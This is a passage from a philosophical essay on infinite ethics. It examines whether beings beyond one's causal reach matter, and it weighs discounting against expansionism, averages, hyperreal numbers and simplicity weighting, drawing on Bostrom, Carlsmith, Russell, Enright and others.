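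Bostrom objects that the agent would then have a duty to do good even when she was certain that it would not increase the world's total value. This is awkward for anyone who thinks acts are right because they make the world better. Carlsmith (2022), in *On infinite ethics*, is less worried, and would be inclined to maximise the welfare one adds: "Size of drop, not size of bucket." That seems right in this case, because the sum doesn't exist and it is better to go by the fact that one person is better off and nobody is worse off.

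Uncertainty about physics is a more serious problem. The causal approach avoids infinities only if each agent can affect finitely many lives. Relativity and current cosmology suggest this is so, but they could be wrong. Suppose an agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that her acts affect infinitely many people. To find an act's expected value, she multiplies the value of each possible effect by its probability and adds up the results. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so if the effects might be infinitely good or infinitely bad, the expected value is undefined. She then can't use expected value to conclude that feeding a village is better than starving it.

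One could instead fix the boundary at the future light cone and ignore everything beyond it, even if we turned out to be able to affect it. Bostrom thinks this is plainly wrong. If engineers discovered how to send signals faster than light, and one such signal could prevent a massacre outside the light cone, under this rule they would have to disregard the victims. The rule might also fail to keep the numbers finite, because in some cosmologies, such as a spatially infinite universe that goes through endless cycles, the light cone could contain infinitely many lives.

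These are good objections to the light-cone rule, but the one from uncertain physics applies to any approach that maximises expected value without an upper limit, not just the causal approach. Someone certain that the universe contains only eight billion people today would face the same problem if she thought there was any chance of affecting infinitely many people in the future. The objection may therefore be a reason to change how we treat small probabilities of infinite value, rather than to include beings we can't affect.

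*Eternal Futures and Finite Agency* raises a different difficulty by asking how anyone could affect the future if, as eternalists believe, it exists in the same way as the present. An eternalist can answer that affecting the future only means that what happens later depends on what we do now, and doesn't require changing the future from one thing into another. What happened in ancient Egypt doesn't depend on us in this way, and neither does anything now happening beyond our light cone.

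### Average utilitarianism and distant aliens

Unreachable beings do alter choices under theories that don't simply add up welfare. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. If *N* people have an average welfare of *A*, adding a person with a welfare of *w* changes the average by

(*NA* + *w*)/(*N* + 1) − *A* = (*w* − *A*)/(*N* + 1)

The new life therefore improves the world only if *w* is above *A*. Suppose eight billion people on Earth have an average welfare of 5, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 6. If nobody else ever lives, having the child is good. But if there are also a trillion aliens with a welfare of 9, the average is about 8.97 and having the child is bad.

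Halberstadt (2022), in *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, considers this fatal to the theory, since the couple and the aliens will never affect each other. Halberstadt's weaker objection is that nobody could apply the theory without knowing what the whole universe contains. One reader, Gurkenglas, pointed out that any theory concerned with consequences requires guesses about the far future, and that we could also guess how happy aliens are. Another, Ben, replied that those theories at least require guesses only about the future light cone.

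The objection predates the example of aliens. Jeff McMahan raised it in 1981, and Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984, in which the happiness of ancient Egyptians bears on whether to have a child today. Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages*, tries to avoid it by averaging welfare within each generation and adding up the averages, so that the Egyptians' welfare no longer affects the decision. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, point out that people born at the same time can be just as irrelevant. An ancient Mesoamerican mother had no more reason than we do to consider the welfare of Egyptians across the Atlantic. If insects count, parents might even have a reason, on Grill's view, to avoid having a child in a year when cicadas hatch in vast numbers.

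Grill's proposal can also favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. Suppose two people with welfare levels of 21 and 31 belong to one generation, and a person with a welfare level of 11 belongs to the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If each person loses one unit of welfare, and the one who had 21 is instead born in the next generation, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45. The total has risen even though all three people are worse off.

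A reader of Halberstadt's post, philh, suggested averaging only over one's future light cone, which excludes the Egyptians and any aliens out of reach. Halberstadt replied that this would work but seemed arbitrary. Joe Rocca, another reader, offered the reason that we should care only about what we can affect. JBlack objected that agents with different light cones would then calculate different averages for the same consequences.

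An example from Tarsney and Thomas shows how much trouble this can cause. Two planners each want the highest average welfare in their own future light cone. The early planner must create either a person with welfare 0, who will die before the late planner chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live after that choice. The late planner must then create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

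| Early planner creates | Late planner creates | Average for early planner | Average for late planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the early planner creates the person at 0, the late planner will leave that life out of her average and create the one person at 6. The early planner's average would then be only 3, so she creates the person at −1 instead. That person's misery leads the late planner to create the three people at 5, and both planners end up with an average of 3.5. Both would have preferred the person at 0 and the three at 5. Although the planners have the same theory and the same information, one person has a life worse than nothing because the early planner needed to influence the late planner's calculation.

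Tarsney and Thomas also think the restriction abandons one of the most appealing ideas in consequentialism, that we have reason to make the world better. It is much less obvious why anyone should want to improve her own light cone if the world as a whole gets worse. The restriction also doesn't remove every irrelevant population. Perhaps 10¹⁶ vertebrates will live in the wild over the next century, and most human choices will hardly affect their number or welfare. They are inside the light cone, so their average welfare would still determine whether the couple should have a child.

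The effect of unaffected beings can be enormous. Suppose that ten billion people now have an average welfare of 1. We can either raise it to 1.5 or prevent a catastrophe, so that 10¹⁷ future people will live with an average welfare of 2. Suppose also that the beings we can't affect have an average welfare of 0. Tarsney and Thomas calculate how many times as much good it would do to prevent the catastrophe, according to average utilitarianism:

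| Beings we can't affect | Value of preventing the catastrophe, compared with raising present welfare |
|---|---|
| None | About 2 times |
| 10¹³ (a low estimate of past mammals, adjusted for brain size and lifespan) | About 4,000 times |
| 10²⁰ (a thousand other civilisations as large as ours might become) | About 40 million times |

For a total utilitarian, the answer is 40 million times in every row. As the number of beings nobody can affect grows, an average utilitarian's choices become more like those of someone who adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below those beings' average welfare.

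### A million elephants out of reach

A similar problem arises for people who think that the last members of a species matter more than the same number of animals in a large population. The forum post *Moral Weight Doesn’t Accrue Linearly* argues that it is worse for a species to fall from 1,000 members to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. A reader asked what someone with this view would pay to save the last 1,000 elephants on Earth in each of these cases:

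- A planet just outside our light cone has a million elephants.
- There are no other elephants anywhere.
- The universe is infinite, and at immense intervals an elephant forms by chance.
- Elephants exist in other branches of a quantum multiverse.

Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a group of elephants is the square root of its size. If only 1,000 elephants exist, saving them adds about 31.6 units of value. If another million exist elsewhere in the universe, saving the same 1,000 adds only about 0.5. How much a conservationist should spend on saving them would then depend on whether those distant elephants exist.

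One reader took this as a reason not to value anything outside the light cone, and another asked whether a herd's value would then vanish when it crossed the boundary. A suggested compromise would weight things by how much one expects to interact with them, giving the sphere a gradual edge. But a being's weight would then depend on where the agent plans to travel.

The reader who posed the puzzle then imagined a traveller in two situations. In the first, she is on Earth with its last 1,000 elephants, and a million more live on a distant planet that she never expects to visit. In the second, she has moved to that planet for good, and Earth's elephants are about to die. If she weights elephants by how much she expects to interact with them, she will pay a lot to save Earth's herd in the first situation but very little in the second, both because she no longer expects to see those elephants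 and because she now has a million others. Before leaving, she would have reason to set aside money for Earth's herd where she couldn't take it back later, even though she knows that the journey won't affect the elephants.

Another participant would pay the same in every case, because they considered the loss of Earth's elephants the extinction of a species whatever exists elsewhere, even a million elephants in a sealed bunker on another planet in our solar system with a video feed. Someone else refused to consider the distant elephants at all, and compared them to elephants in a novel. Refusing may be a sensible defence against manipulative arguments, but it doesn't help someone who has good evidence that the elephants exist.

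Paying the same in every case is the most stable answer, but it requires limiting the extra value to something local, such as the survival of Earth's elephants as a population with its own history. Each elephant's welfare can still count equally wherever it lives, and be added up. If a person instead values the existence of elephants somewhere in the universe, her answer will depend on cosmology. Perhaps she shouldn't want to avoid this, since distant elephants would give her what she values.

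### Is a bounded utility function a sphere?

Some people want to limit the sphere because of a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands a small sum and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if he doesn't get it. His threat is almost certainly empty, but he can always name a number large enough to make paying him look worthwhile. In an online discussion, one participant proposed a limited "sphere of consequence", and another proposed a bounded utility function, which stays within fixed limits however many people an outcome affects. The first participant replied that this was the same idea, except that the sphere would fade out gradually.

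He then argued that defenders of bounded utility face a dilemma. They could keep utility bounded by giving much more weight to people near the agent, but this amounts to discounting by distance. Or they could count everyone equally, but then the deaths of huge numbers of people would make almost no difference to utility in a vast enough universe. This would imply that someone should keep her Mars bar even if a tyrant threatened to destroy South America unless she handed it over.

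Suppose the utility of *n* equally happy people is *n*/(*n* + 10 billion), which never reaches 1. With eight billion people in existence, losing South America's 430 million people would reduce utility by about 0.014. If another 10²⁰ people lived elsewhere, the same loss would reduce it by about 4 × 10⁻²².

However, it doesn't follow that she should keep the Mars bar. If her pleasure in eating it is part of the same total, its value shrinks by the same factor as the continent's. A function that always rises with total welfare ranks outcomes that involve no risk exactly as the total does, so losing the continent is still far worse than losing the Mars bar. The example works only if she values the Mars bar outside the bounded function.

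The difficulty arises when she doesn't know how large the universe is. Suppose she is almost sure that the other 10²⁰ people exist, and thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that nobody lives beyond Earth. One policy would save South America if the universe is vast, and another would save a single person if it is small. With the function above, the second policy has about 70,000 times the expected value of the first. She would act as if the universe were small, because her acts make much difference to utility only in that case.

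One participant answered the dilemma by suggesting a utility function with several parts, such as the number of people alive and the fraction of them who live good lives. This doesn't help much, because losing a continent also barely changes that fraction if there are 10²⁰ other people. The participant accepted that an infinite universe would require something like caring more about people nearby.

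A bounded function that counts everyone equally also isn't really a sphere, because no one is at the centre or near the edge. Each additional person adds less to the total than the one before, but no particular person is the additional one, so a woman in Leeds and an alien in a remote galaxy affect the total equally. The function becomes a sphere only if it counts people in order of distance, which is the other half of the dilemma.

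### Influence through similar choices

The argument so far assumes that people can affect only what their acts cause. This fits causal decision theory, which says an agent should choose acts for their effects. Under evidential decision theory, she should instead choose the act that would give her the best news about the world, including news about places she can't causally influence.

Carlsmith imagines someone deciding whether to give $5,000 to save a life or spend it on a family holiday. If the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many people very similar to her, facing nearly the same choice. Her donation would be strong evidence that they donate too, so under evidential decision theory it counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Some other non-causal theories give the same result.

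If this is right, the causal approach no longer keeps the numbers finite, and things outside an agent's light cone can matter to her choice. Tarsney and Thomas note that they can treat unreachable populations as unaffected only because they assume causal decision theory. The region that matters would depend on where similar decision-makers are, rather than forming a sphere around the agent. It would include a sick child near a distant donor who thinks as she does, but not an animal on a planet where nobody makes decisions like hers. Her influence on others would depend on how similarly they think, not how far away they are. If her donating made a stranger 10 percentage points more likely to give enough to save a life, she might count that as a tenth of a life saved.

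Correlated choices often leave the comparison between two acts unchanged, because they multiply losses as well as gains. If a million similar agents choose as the donor does, the donor must compare a million lives with a million holidays, which is the same comparison as one life with one holiday. Correlation matters more to an average utilitarian, for whom a choice to have one child would be evidence of a million births. It could also give distant agents reasons to cooperate. If people on Earth protected something that distant strangers care about, this would be evidence that similar strangers were protecting what people on Earth care about.

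This reasoning increases what an agent can take credit for, but it doesn't give more weight to anyone's welfare, however distant they are. It also depends on a disputed theory of choice, since a causal decision theorist would say that the donor merely learns what the others do.

### Is the value we can affect finite?

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that ethics can guide decisions without dealing with infinities. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. A finite region contains a finite amount of matter, which can form only finitely many beings and store a finite amount of information. Anyone who values something must represent that value physically, so the value they can assign is also limited. The value at stake in any decision is therefore finite, even if the universe is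 infinite.

They illustrate the limits with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years. Even if humanity had settled the whole Milky Way by then, it could physically store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits of information. They conclude that growth must eventually slow from exponential to polynomial, as in PhilGoetz's model of expansion.

Someone might consider a life infinitely more valuable than any number of blueberries. Sandberg and Manheim reply that if the reachable universe can hold at most *M* blueberries, she can value a life at *M* + 1 blueberries and make all the same choices. This works when outcomes are certain. But if a life were infinitely valuable, even the smallest chance of saving one would be worth more than all the blueberries, and a finite value can't reproduce that.

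They therefore argue that some probabilities are too small to matter. In their example, Robert turns down a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. Suppose he won, and his bank statements, friends and newspapers all confirmed it. This evidence might be 10⁵⁰ times more likely if he had won than if he had lost, but he would still have to believe that he had probably lost. Sandberg and Manheim think it absurd to choose a prize that one could never believe one had received. They propose ignoring any probability so low that no possible evidence could overcome it.

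Even if this is right, current physics could still be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim admit they can't rule this out, but they think new theories usually build on old ones and have tended to reveal tighter limits. A reader of their forum post *The Upper Limit of Value* put the chance that physics allows infinities above 0.1%, which is far too high to dismiss as one might dismiss Pascal's mugger. Robert's case doesn't help here, because ordinary scientific evidence could easily overcome odds of a thousand to one.

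There may also be ways to get infinite value from finite resources. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), a civilisation could make a finite supply of energy last for infinitely many years of conscious experience by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between equal periods of activity. This would probably fail if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, because space would then never cool below a certain temperature, and each period of thought would use at least a minimum amount of energy. But that too depends on how dark energy behaves in the distant future.

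Carlsmith agrees that our causal influence is probably finite, but he thinks infinities still matter in practice, because we can't rule out new physics that would let us create infinite universes, and because our choices may be correlated with those of infinitely many similar people. Sandberg and Manheim accept that non-causal decision theories could lead to infinite value in some cosmologies. But they find it "a bit perverse" to use these theories against ordinary consequentialism, since people usually defend them by pointing to their good consequences. This is a weak reply to Carlsmith, who asks what follows if a donor's choice really is evidence about distant donors. Whether she should act on that evidence doesn't depend on how people defend the theories.

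Carlsmith also thinks that ethics should offer guidance on infinite cases even if we never face one. Someone who could create either an infinite heaven or an infinite hell should not have to flip a coin. Manheim answered in an online exchange that people form moral rules from a few familiar cases and then trust those rules far outside them, much as an image classifier trained only on small black cats might reject a large grey one. This warning is reasonable for finely balanced puzzles, but the choice between heaven and hell is not finely balanced, and an agent who could rank only finite totals would have no basis for making it.

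## Discounting as an answer to an infinite universe

Inflation, an influential theory of the universe's first moments, implies that the universe is infinite, though physicists still dispute it. An infinite universe would almost certainly contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. Adding up their welfare gives no usable total, but a steep enough discount can make the total finite. This is probably the best theoretical argument for discounting, and it doesn't depend on the intuition that nearness matters.

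### Infinitarian paralysis

If a woman in Leeds adds 50 units of welfare in Malawi, the total welfare of an infinite universe is still infinite or undefined, and nothing else she does can improve it either. Bostrom calls this problem infinitarian paralysis. He points out that it would make feeding the starving no better than committing genocide, and he thinks we should reject any ethical theory that implies this.

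An infinite universe is a problem for other theories besides total utilitarianism. An average over infinitely many people doesn't rise when one of them becomes happier. Someone who believes in special duties to her family and also in a general duty to increase welfare could no longer use the general duty to choose between actions. Even a small chance that the universe is infinite makes expected total welfare infinite or undefined, whatever she does.

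### How a discount restores a ranking

If the first person in an endless row has a weight of 1, the next a half, the next a quarter, and so on, the weights add up to 2.

| Welfare along the row | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Infinite | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2, 1, … | Infinite | 2.25 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, … | Infinite | 4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | Undefined | 0.67 |

The discount lets us say that making the third person happier is better, and that making everyone happier is better still. But the third person's gain would add four times as much value if it went to the first person.

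Bostrom rejects this solution. If infinitely many people are alive at once, a discount over time alone would not be enough, and we would have to discount over space too. He agrees with Parfit that a discount per yard is absurd. He adds that no fixed discount can guarantee a finite total. If the weights halve as before but welfare doubles from each person to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), each person adds exactly 1 to the weighted total, which is infinite again.

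Carlsmith uses the same kind of example in *On infinite ethics*, but against a discount based on simplicity rather than distance. If everyone in the doubling row had a million times as much welfare, the weighted total would still be infinite, so the discounter couldn't call the new row better, even though everyone in it is better off.

One reply is that welfare at any one value location has an upper limit. A value location is anything whose welfare is counted separately in the sum, such as a person, a moment of experience or a region of spacetime. A life might contain any finite amount of welfare if it lasted long enough, but a single moment of experience probably can't. Carlsmith suspects this reply is a dodge, since other philosophers routinely discuss worlds where welfare rises without limit, as in the series 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. But if the first location gets full weight and each later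 one gets half the weight of the one before, that series adds up to 4. Such a discount fails only if welfare grows exponentially forever, and the physical limits that Sandberg and Manheim describe make that unlikely in any region of fixed size.

The discounter could also compare the two doubling rows person by person. Each person in the richer row adds 999,999 more weighted units than the corresponding person in the other, so the richer row is better even though neither total is finite. This comparison resolves Carlsmith's example, but it doesn't give either row a finite value to multiply by a probability.

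Bostrom thinks the only way to guarantee a finite total would be to give no weight to anyone beyond some distance. This would create an "ethics-free zone" and make "a travesty of aggregative consequentialism". It would still fail if a single location could have infinite value. If welfare has an upper limit, the discounter doesn't need such a zone, but her view comes close to creating one. Suppose welfare always lies between 0 and 1, the first person has a weight of 1, and each later person has half the weight of the one before. Everyone after the tenth person then has a combined weight of 1/512. If one world is ahead by more than that among the first ten people, nothing that happens to the infinitely many others can change the ranking. Economists call this kind of result a dictatorship of the present.

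### The impossibility results

The forum post *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* observes that economists working on sustainable development have got further with these problems than philosophers have. They usually ask how to rank endless streams of welfare, and they would like a ranking to meet these conditions:

- **Pareto:** a world that is better for someone and worse for no one is better.
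- **Anonymity:** exchanging two people's levels of welfare makes a world neither better nor worse.
- **Completeness:** of any two worlds, either one is better or they are equally good.

Simple addition meets all of them when the population is finite. In an infinite population, even the first two conflict if we extend Anonymity to infinitely many exchanges at once. Suppose welfare along a row is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. Every third person then rises from 0 to 1, which gives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The second row is better by Pareto. But both rows contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so we could also turn one into the other by rearranging who has what, and extended Anonymity therefore makes them equally good.

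Most philosophers keep Pareto and limit Anonymity to finitely many exchanges. Enright's undergraduate dissertation, *Infinite Ethics and the Social Discount Rate* (2025), surveys what this means for Completeness. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no rule satisfying both Pareto and this limited Anonymity can give every world a real number, with higher numbers for better worlds. A complete ranking without numbers exists, but mathematicians can prove this only with the axiom of choice, which lets them assume infinitely many choices without giving a rule for making them. William Zame showed in 2007 that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so we could not use it to look up whether one world is better than another.

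In 1995, Luc Lauwers proved that a complete ranking must include a discount if it satisfies Pareto, adds up welfare, and is continuous. A continuous ranking never jumps when people's welfare changes by a tiny amount.

In a weighted sum, everyone needs a positive weight, or making some people happier would not count as an improvement. But if infinitely many people had a weight of at least one millionth, a world in which they all had a welfare of 1 would have an infinite total. So to keep the total finite, only finitely many people can have a weight above any given positive threshold, however small. This doesn't mean that weight must fall with distance, since the same would be true if we listed people by height or in alphabetical order.

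These results make discounting respectable by showing that the alternatives also have drawbacks. When welfare has an upper limit, a discounted sum gives a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and has a one-line formula, but it violates Anonymity. Anyone who insists on Anonymity must accept a ranking that is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly. Enright notes that economists had largely abandoned Ramsey's opposition to discounting by about 1965, partly because models with an endless future gave no definite answers without a discount.

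Gaps in a ranking of infinite worlds may be much easier to accept than unequal moral weights. If two infinite worlds differ in very complicated ways, it isn't obvious that one must be at least as good as the other. It matters more whether people can still use an incomplete ranking to answer the questions they actually face.

### Comparing totals over growing regions

The main rival to discounting, expansionism, counts everyone in full. In 1997, Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed comparing two infinite worlds by drawing a ball around a point in each and letting both balls grow. One world is better if, whichever point we start from, the total value inside its ball eventually exceeds the other's and stays higher.

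Bostrom gives the example of a hotel with infinitely many rooms in a row and one guest in each. In one version, the guests' welfare repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0, and in the other, 1, 0, 0.

| Rooms counted | Pattern 1, 1, 0 | Pattern 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The first hotel stays ahead, so it is better. Expansionism also avoids paralysis, because if the manager makes one guest happier by 1 unit, the hotel stays exactly 1 unit ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

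But both hotels have infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many unhappy ones, so the manager of the worse hotel could turn it into the better one by moving guests between rooms, without changing how anyone feels. Exchanging two guests, or a million, never has this effect, because the totals return to what they were once the ball contains all of their rooms. Under a discount, exchanging just the guests in rooms 1 and 2 is enough to change the total.

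Expansionism can even rank one world above another in which everyone is better off. Suppose people live one mile apart along an endless road that starts at a town, and each has a welfare of 1. In a second world, the same people each have a welfare of 2 but live three miles apart. Within 300 miles of the town, the first world has 300 units of welfare and the second has only 200, and the first stays ahead as the region grows. Because of such conflicts, Askell (2018) argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that a ranking should satisfy Pareto for people rather than for places.

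A discount over space does no better in this case. If weight halves with every mile from the town, the first world has a weighted total of 1 and the second about 0.29. A weighted total satisfies Pareto only for whatever the weights are attached to, so someone who wants Pareto to hold for people has to attach the weights to people and keep them fixed when people move. Expansionists could also count people instead of places, but they would need an order in which to count them. Vallentyne and Kagan suggest that places and times may have a natural order but that people don't.

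The choice of value location can reverse a verdict. In Cain's 1995 example, infinitely many immortal people are happy, but a sphere of suffering starts to grow at a steady rate, and anyone it reaches suffers forever. At any moment, only finitely many people are suffering and infinitely many are happy, but each person has a finite period of happiness followed by an eternity of suffering. The world therefore looks wonderful if we add up welfare moment by moment, and terrible if we add it up person by person. For an expansionist who adds up welfare within a growing ball in spacetime, the answer depends on whether the ball grows faster than the sphere of suffering.

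Enright also repeats an objection from Carlsmith. If life on every planet is good on balance, pulling all the planets an inch closer together makes welfare slightly denser everywhere. Over a large enough region, this gain outweighs any finite number of new dystopias. It seems absurd to create even one dystopia just to move planets closer together.

Uncertainty causes further trouble because expansionism ranks worlds without measuring how much better one is than another. Frank Arntzenius proposed calculating the expected welfare at each location before comparing growing regions. A 60% chance of 2 units everywhere and a 40% chance of nothing becomes 1.2 units everywhere, which is better than a certain 1 unit everywhere. This solves simple cases, but the result can depend on whether we add up over locations or over possible outcomes first. Wilkinson's version of expansionism addresses a separate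 problem, which is that observers moving at different speeds disagree about the regions.

### Averages and infinite numbers

We could instead rank infinite worlds by their average welfare per unit of space and time. The hotel with the pattern 1, 1, 0 averages two thirds, and the other averages one third. Marcus Pivato has defended a theory based on these averages, taken over larger and larger regions. An average is a number, so we can multiply it by a probability, which we can't do with a bare ranking.

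But averages bring back the paralysis for ordinary acts. If someone adds 50 units of welfare, the average over a billion places rises by 0.00000005, and the increase approaches zero as the region grows. An average can therefore help compare whole universes, but it can't help a woman decide where to pay for an operation. The average also depends on how far apart people live, so spreading the same people out would lower it. Bostrom adds that many uneven worlds have no such average.

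Hyperreal numbers can represent small improvements to an infinite total. They include infinitely large numbers but follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding 2 to an infinite number makes it larger. If an infinite row of people with a welfare of 1 each has a total of ω, raising one person's welfare to 3 makes the total ω + 2. The difficulty arises when running totals rise and fall without approaching a limit. If the welfare levels repeat the pattern 1, −2, 1, the running totals are 1, −1, 0, 1, −1, 0 and so on. Whether this row is better than an empty one, worse or exactly as good depends on the choice of a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, and we have no ethical grounds for choosing one ultrafilter over another.

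Enright argues that this is much more arbitrary than choosing a discount rate, since a discount can at least reflect something people care about, such as their communities or their ability to help. Still, he thinks the best alternative to discounting is a method Pivato published in 2008. It uses hyperreals to give a complete ranking that satisfies Pareto and Anonymity. The method is consistent with Zame's theorem because it needs a kind of ultrafilter that nobody can explicitly describe. The ultrafilter affects the method's verdicts only in rather unusual cases.

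### Weighting by simplicity

UDASSA, short for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-sampling assumption", is a discount that doesn't depend on where the agent is. It gives people more weight if a shorter computer program can pick them out. The program has to specify both a world and a location in it, and each extra bit (a 0 or a 1) in the shortest such program halves the weight. As long as no program is the beginning of a longer one, the weights add up to at most 1. Total weighted welfare is therefore finite if welfare at any location is bounded by a fixed limit.

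Suppose we know the layout of the infinite hotel and need only specify a room. A typical room with a 100-digit number takes at least 332 bits, so its guest has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. But a short program can write a 1 followed by 99 zeros. If it takes 30 bits, the guest in that room has a weight of about a billionth, vastly more than most of her neighbours. She has more weight because her room number is rounder, not because she is closer to the entrance.

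This discount is agent-neutral, because Ada in Lagos and Luis in Lima would give everyone the same weights if they used the same programming language. But the choice of language is arbitrary. If a 100-bit program can translate one language into another, switching languages can change a weight by a factor of up to 10³⁰. A language with a very short name for Leeds would give extra weight to people in Leeds, much as measuring distance from Greenwich would favour people in Greenwich.

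Enright reports that Holden Karnofsky, who favours UDASSA, thinks of discounting by time and space as the "stupid version" of the idea. Supporters claim that weighting by simplicity also helps to answer questions about probability and decision theory, which would give it a justification that distance lacks. In Mueller's 2017 version, physical distance does not affect weight, and brains formed by random fluctuations have very little weight.

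A defender could compare these weights to probabilities. If we flip a fair coin until it lands tails, infinitely many of the possible outcomes involve more than 100 heads, but nobody objects to giving all of them together almost no weight. This comparison would be convincing if only one guest in the hotel were real and we didn't know which. But all the guests exist, and it is unclear why a guest's room number should affect how much his pain counts.

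### Russell's *Problems for Impartiality*

The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell thinks discounting deserves more attention because impartiality causes ethical problems as well as technical ones. His paper *Problems for Impartiality* (2022) is about which outcomes are better overall, not whether a parent may favour her own child. In his first example, an accident leaves a store of dangerous matter that threatens two planets. An official can leave the matter alone or bury it. Burying it would spare one planet, chosen at random, but the harm to the other would come later and last longer.

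| Chance | If she leaves it | If she buries it | Generations harmed, counting each planet separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Generation 1 suffers on both planets | Generations 2–3 suffer on one planet | 2 |
| 2/9 | Generations 2–3 suffer on both | Generations 4–7 suffer on one | 4 |
| 4/27 | Generations 4–7 suffer on both | Generations 8–15 suffer on one | 8 |

The pattern continues forever. In every row, both options harm the same number of people, so if everyone counts equally, burying the matter is certain to turn out no better. But it reduces the risk to every person. The first generation's risk falls from a third to zero, the risk to generations 2 and 3 falls from 2/9 to 1/6, and everyone after them also faces a quarter less risk. It seems obvious that an option must be better if it improves everyone's prospects, and just as obvious that it can't be better if it is sure to turn out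 no better. An impartial official has to reject one of these principles.

The conflict arises because the expected number of victims is infinite, since each row has twice as many victims as the last and is two thirds as likely. The puzzle requires that there be no limit on how many victims there could be, but it doesn't require an infinite population, because the number of victims in any row is finite.

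A discounter can keep both principles. Burying the matter delays the harm, so she judges the outcome in every row to be less bad and agrees with the people at risk that she should bury it. But she must also believe that moving the same suffering to later generations is an improvement. Parfit would find that outrageous. Russell admits that it may be outrageous but denies that it is indefensible.

In another of Russell's examples, we can either have a certain utopia that lasts a trillion trillion years or take a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of a utopia that lasts forever. He argues that impartiality makes it very hard to avoid choosing the gamble, even if the certain utopia lasted a billion times as long or the chance of the eternal one were a billion times smaller. Malaria nets, and even humanity's next million years, would matter only as tiebreakers between options with exactly equal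 chances of infinite good. Since nobody knows which acts make an eternal utopia more likely, we would have almost no idea what to do.

Discounting avoids this because it gives an eternal utopia a finite value. Russell suggests the rate could be extremely small, so that Cleopatra's dessert would not outweigh someone's death from cancer today. But a very small rate takes a very long time to have any effect. In his example, the certain utopia is better only if the annual rate is above about 10⁻⁴⁸. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰ a year, the long shot would still be better unless the certain utopia lasted far longer.

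Russell also suggests that the correct discount may be vague. If many discount functions are equally acceptable, and some give more weight to a distant person than to us, it would not be definitely true that we matter more. This makes the view less self-centred, but it would also leave many choices between near and distant people without a definite answer, and discounting was meant to remove such gaps. Russell ends by saying he doesn't know whether impartiality is true.

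### Compensation, Separability and Stochastic Dominance

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, proves that no ranking of risky options can satisfy all of these principles:

- **Compensation:** if we make things worse nearby, we can always make up for it by making things sufficiently better far away, and the other way round.
- **Separability:** if two options differ only in what happens here, what is happening in a distant galaxy makes no difference to which is better.
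- **Stochastic Dominance:** an option is better if we can match it with the other's possible results, chance for chance, so that it comes out ahead every time.

Suppose that only the number of happy lives matters. In lottery W, we flip a coin until it lands heads. There are 2 happy lives if this happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y use the same flips and one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, X gives 1 happy life and Y gives one less than twice W's result. If it lands tails, the two results are swapped.

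| Bonus coin | First heads | W | X | Y | Two copies of W | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Flip 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heads | Flip 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Tails | Flip 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Tails | Flip 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

Taken alone, X has a one-half chance of 1 life, a quarter chance of 3 and an eighth chance of 7. W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so W is better than X by Stochastic Dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason. Separability then implies that running W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than running X here and Y there. But the last two columns are identical, so both combinations give the same number of lives however the coins land.

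This also limits the claim that welfare beyond our reach cancels out when we compare acts. It still cancels in each row of the table, but the expected number of lives in W is infinite, so we can't subtract expected totals. Russell considers Stochastic Dominance very secure, which would mean giving up Separability or Compensation instead. Without Separability, the choice between W and X could depend on whether there is a lottery in another galaxy that nobody here can affect.

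Discounting keeps Separability and gives up Compensation. Russell describes a model in which the value of each galaxy has an upper limit. If a distant galaxy is already close to its limit, no number of extra happy lives there can make up for a great loss nearby. He mentions exponentially discounting the individuals in each galaxy as one way to get such a limit.

Only some kinds of discount avoid the contradiction. If the weight of a distant life never falls below 1/500, the floor Mogensen suggests for our descendants, then 500 distant lives can always make up for one nearby, so Compensation holds and the contradiction returns. Russell's model also doesn't require the nearer galaxy to have the higher limit. The theorem is therefore a reason to limit how much value any region can contain, but not to favour the regions nearest us.

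### Can impartial sums be extended?

Enright goes further than Russell, arguing that nobody has proposed anything better than discounting for infinite worlds, and that a consequentialist who takes such worlds seriously must discount with respect to something, though he leaves open what. He thinks we can no longer rely on the intuition behind the usual case against discounting, which is that someone's place in an ordering can't affect how much they matter, because every current theory of infinite worlds makes the order in which we add up welfare important.

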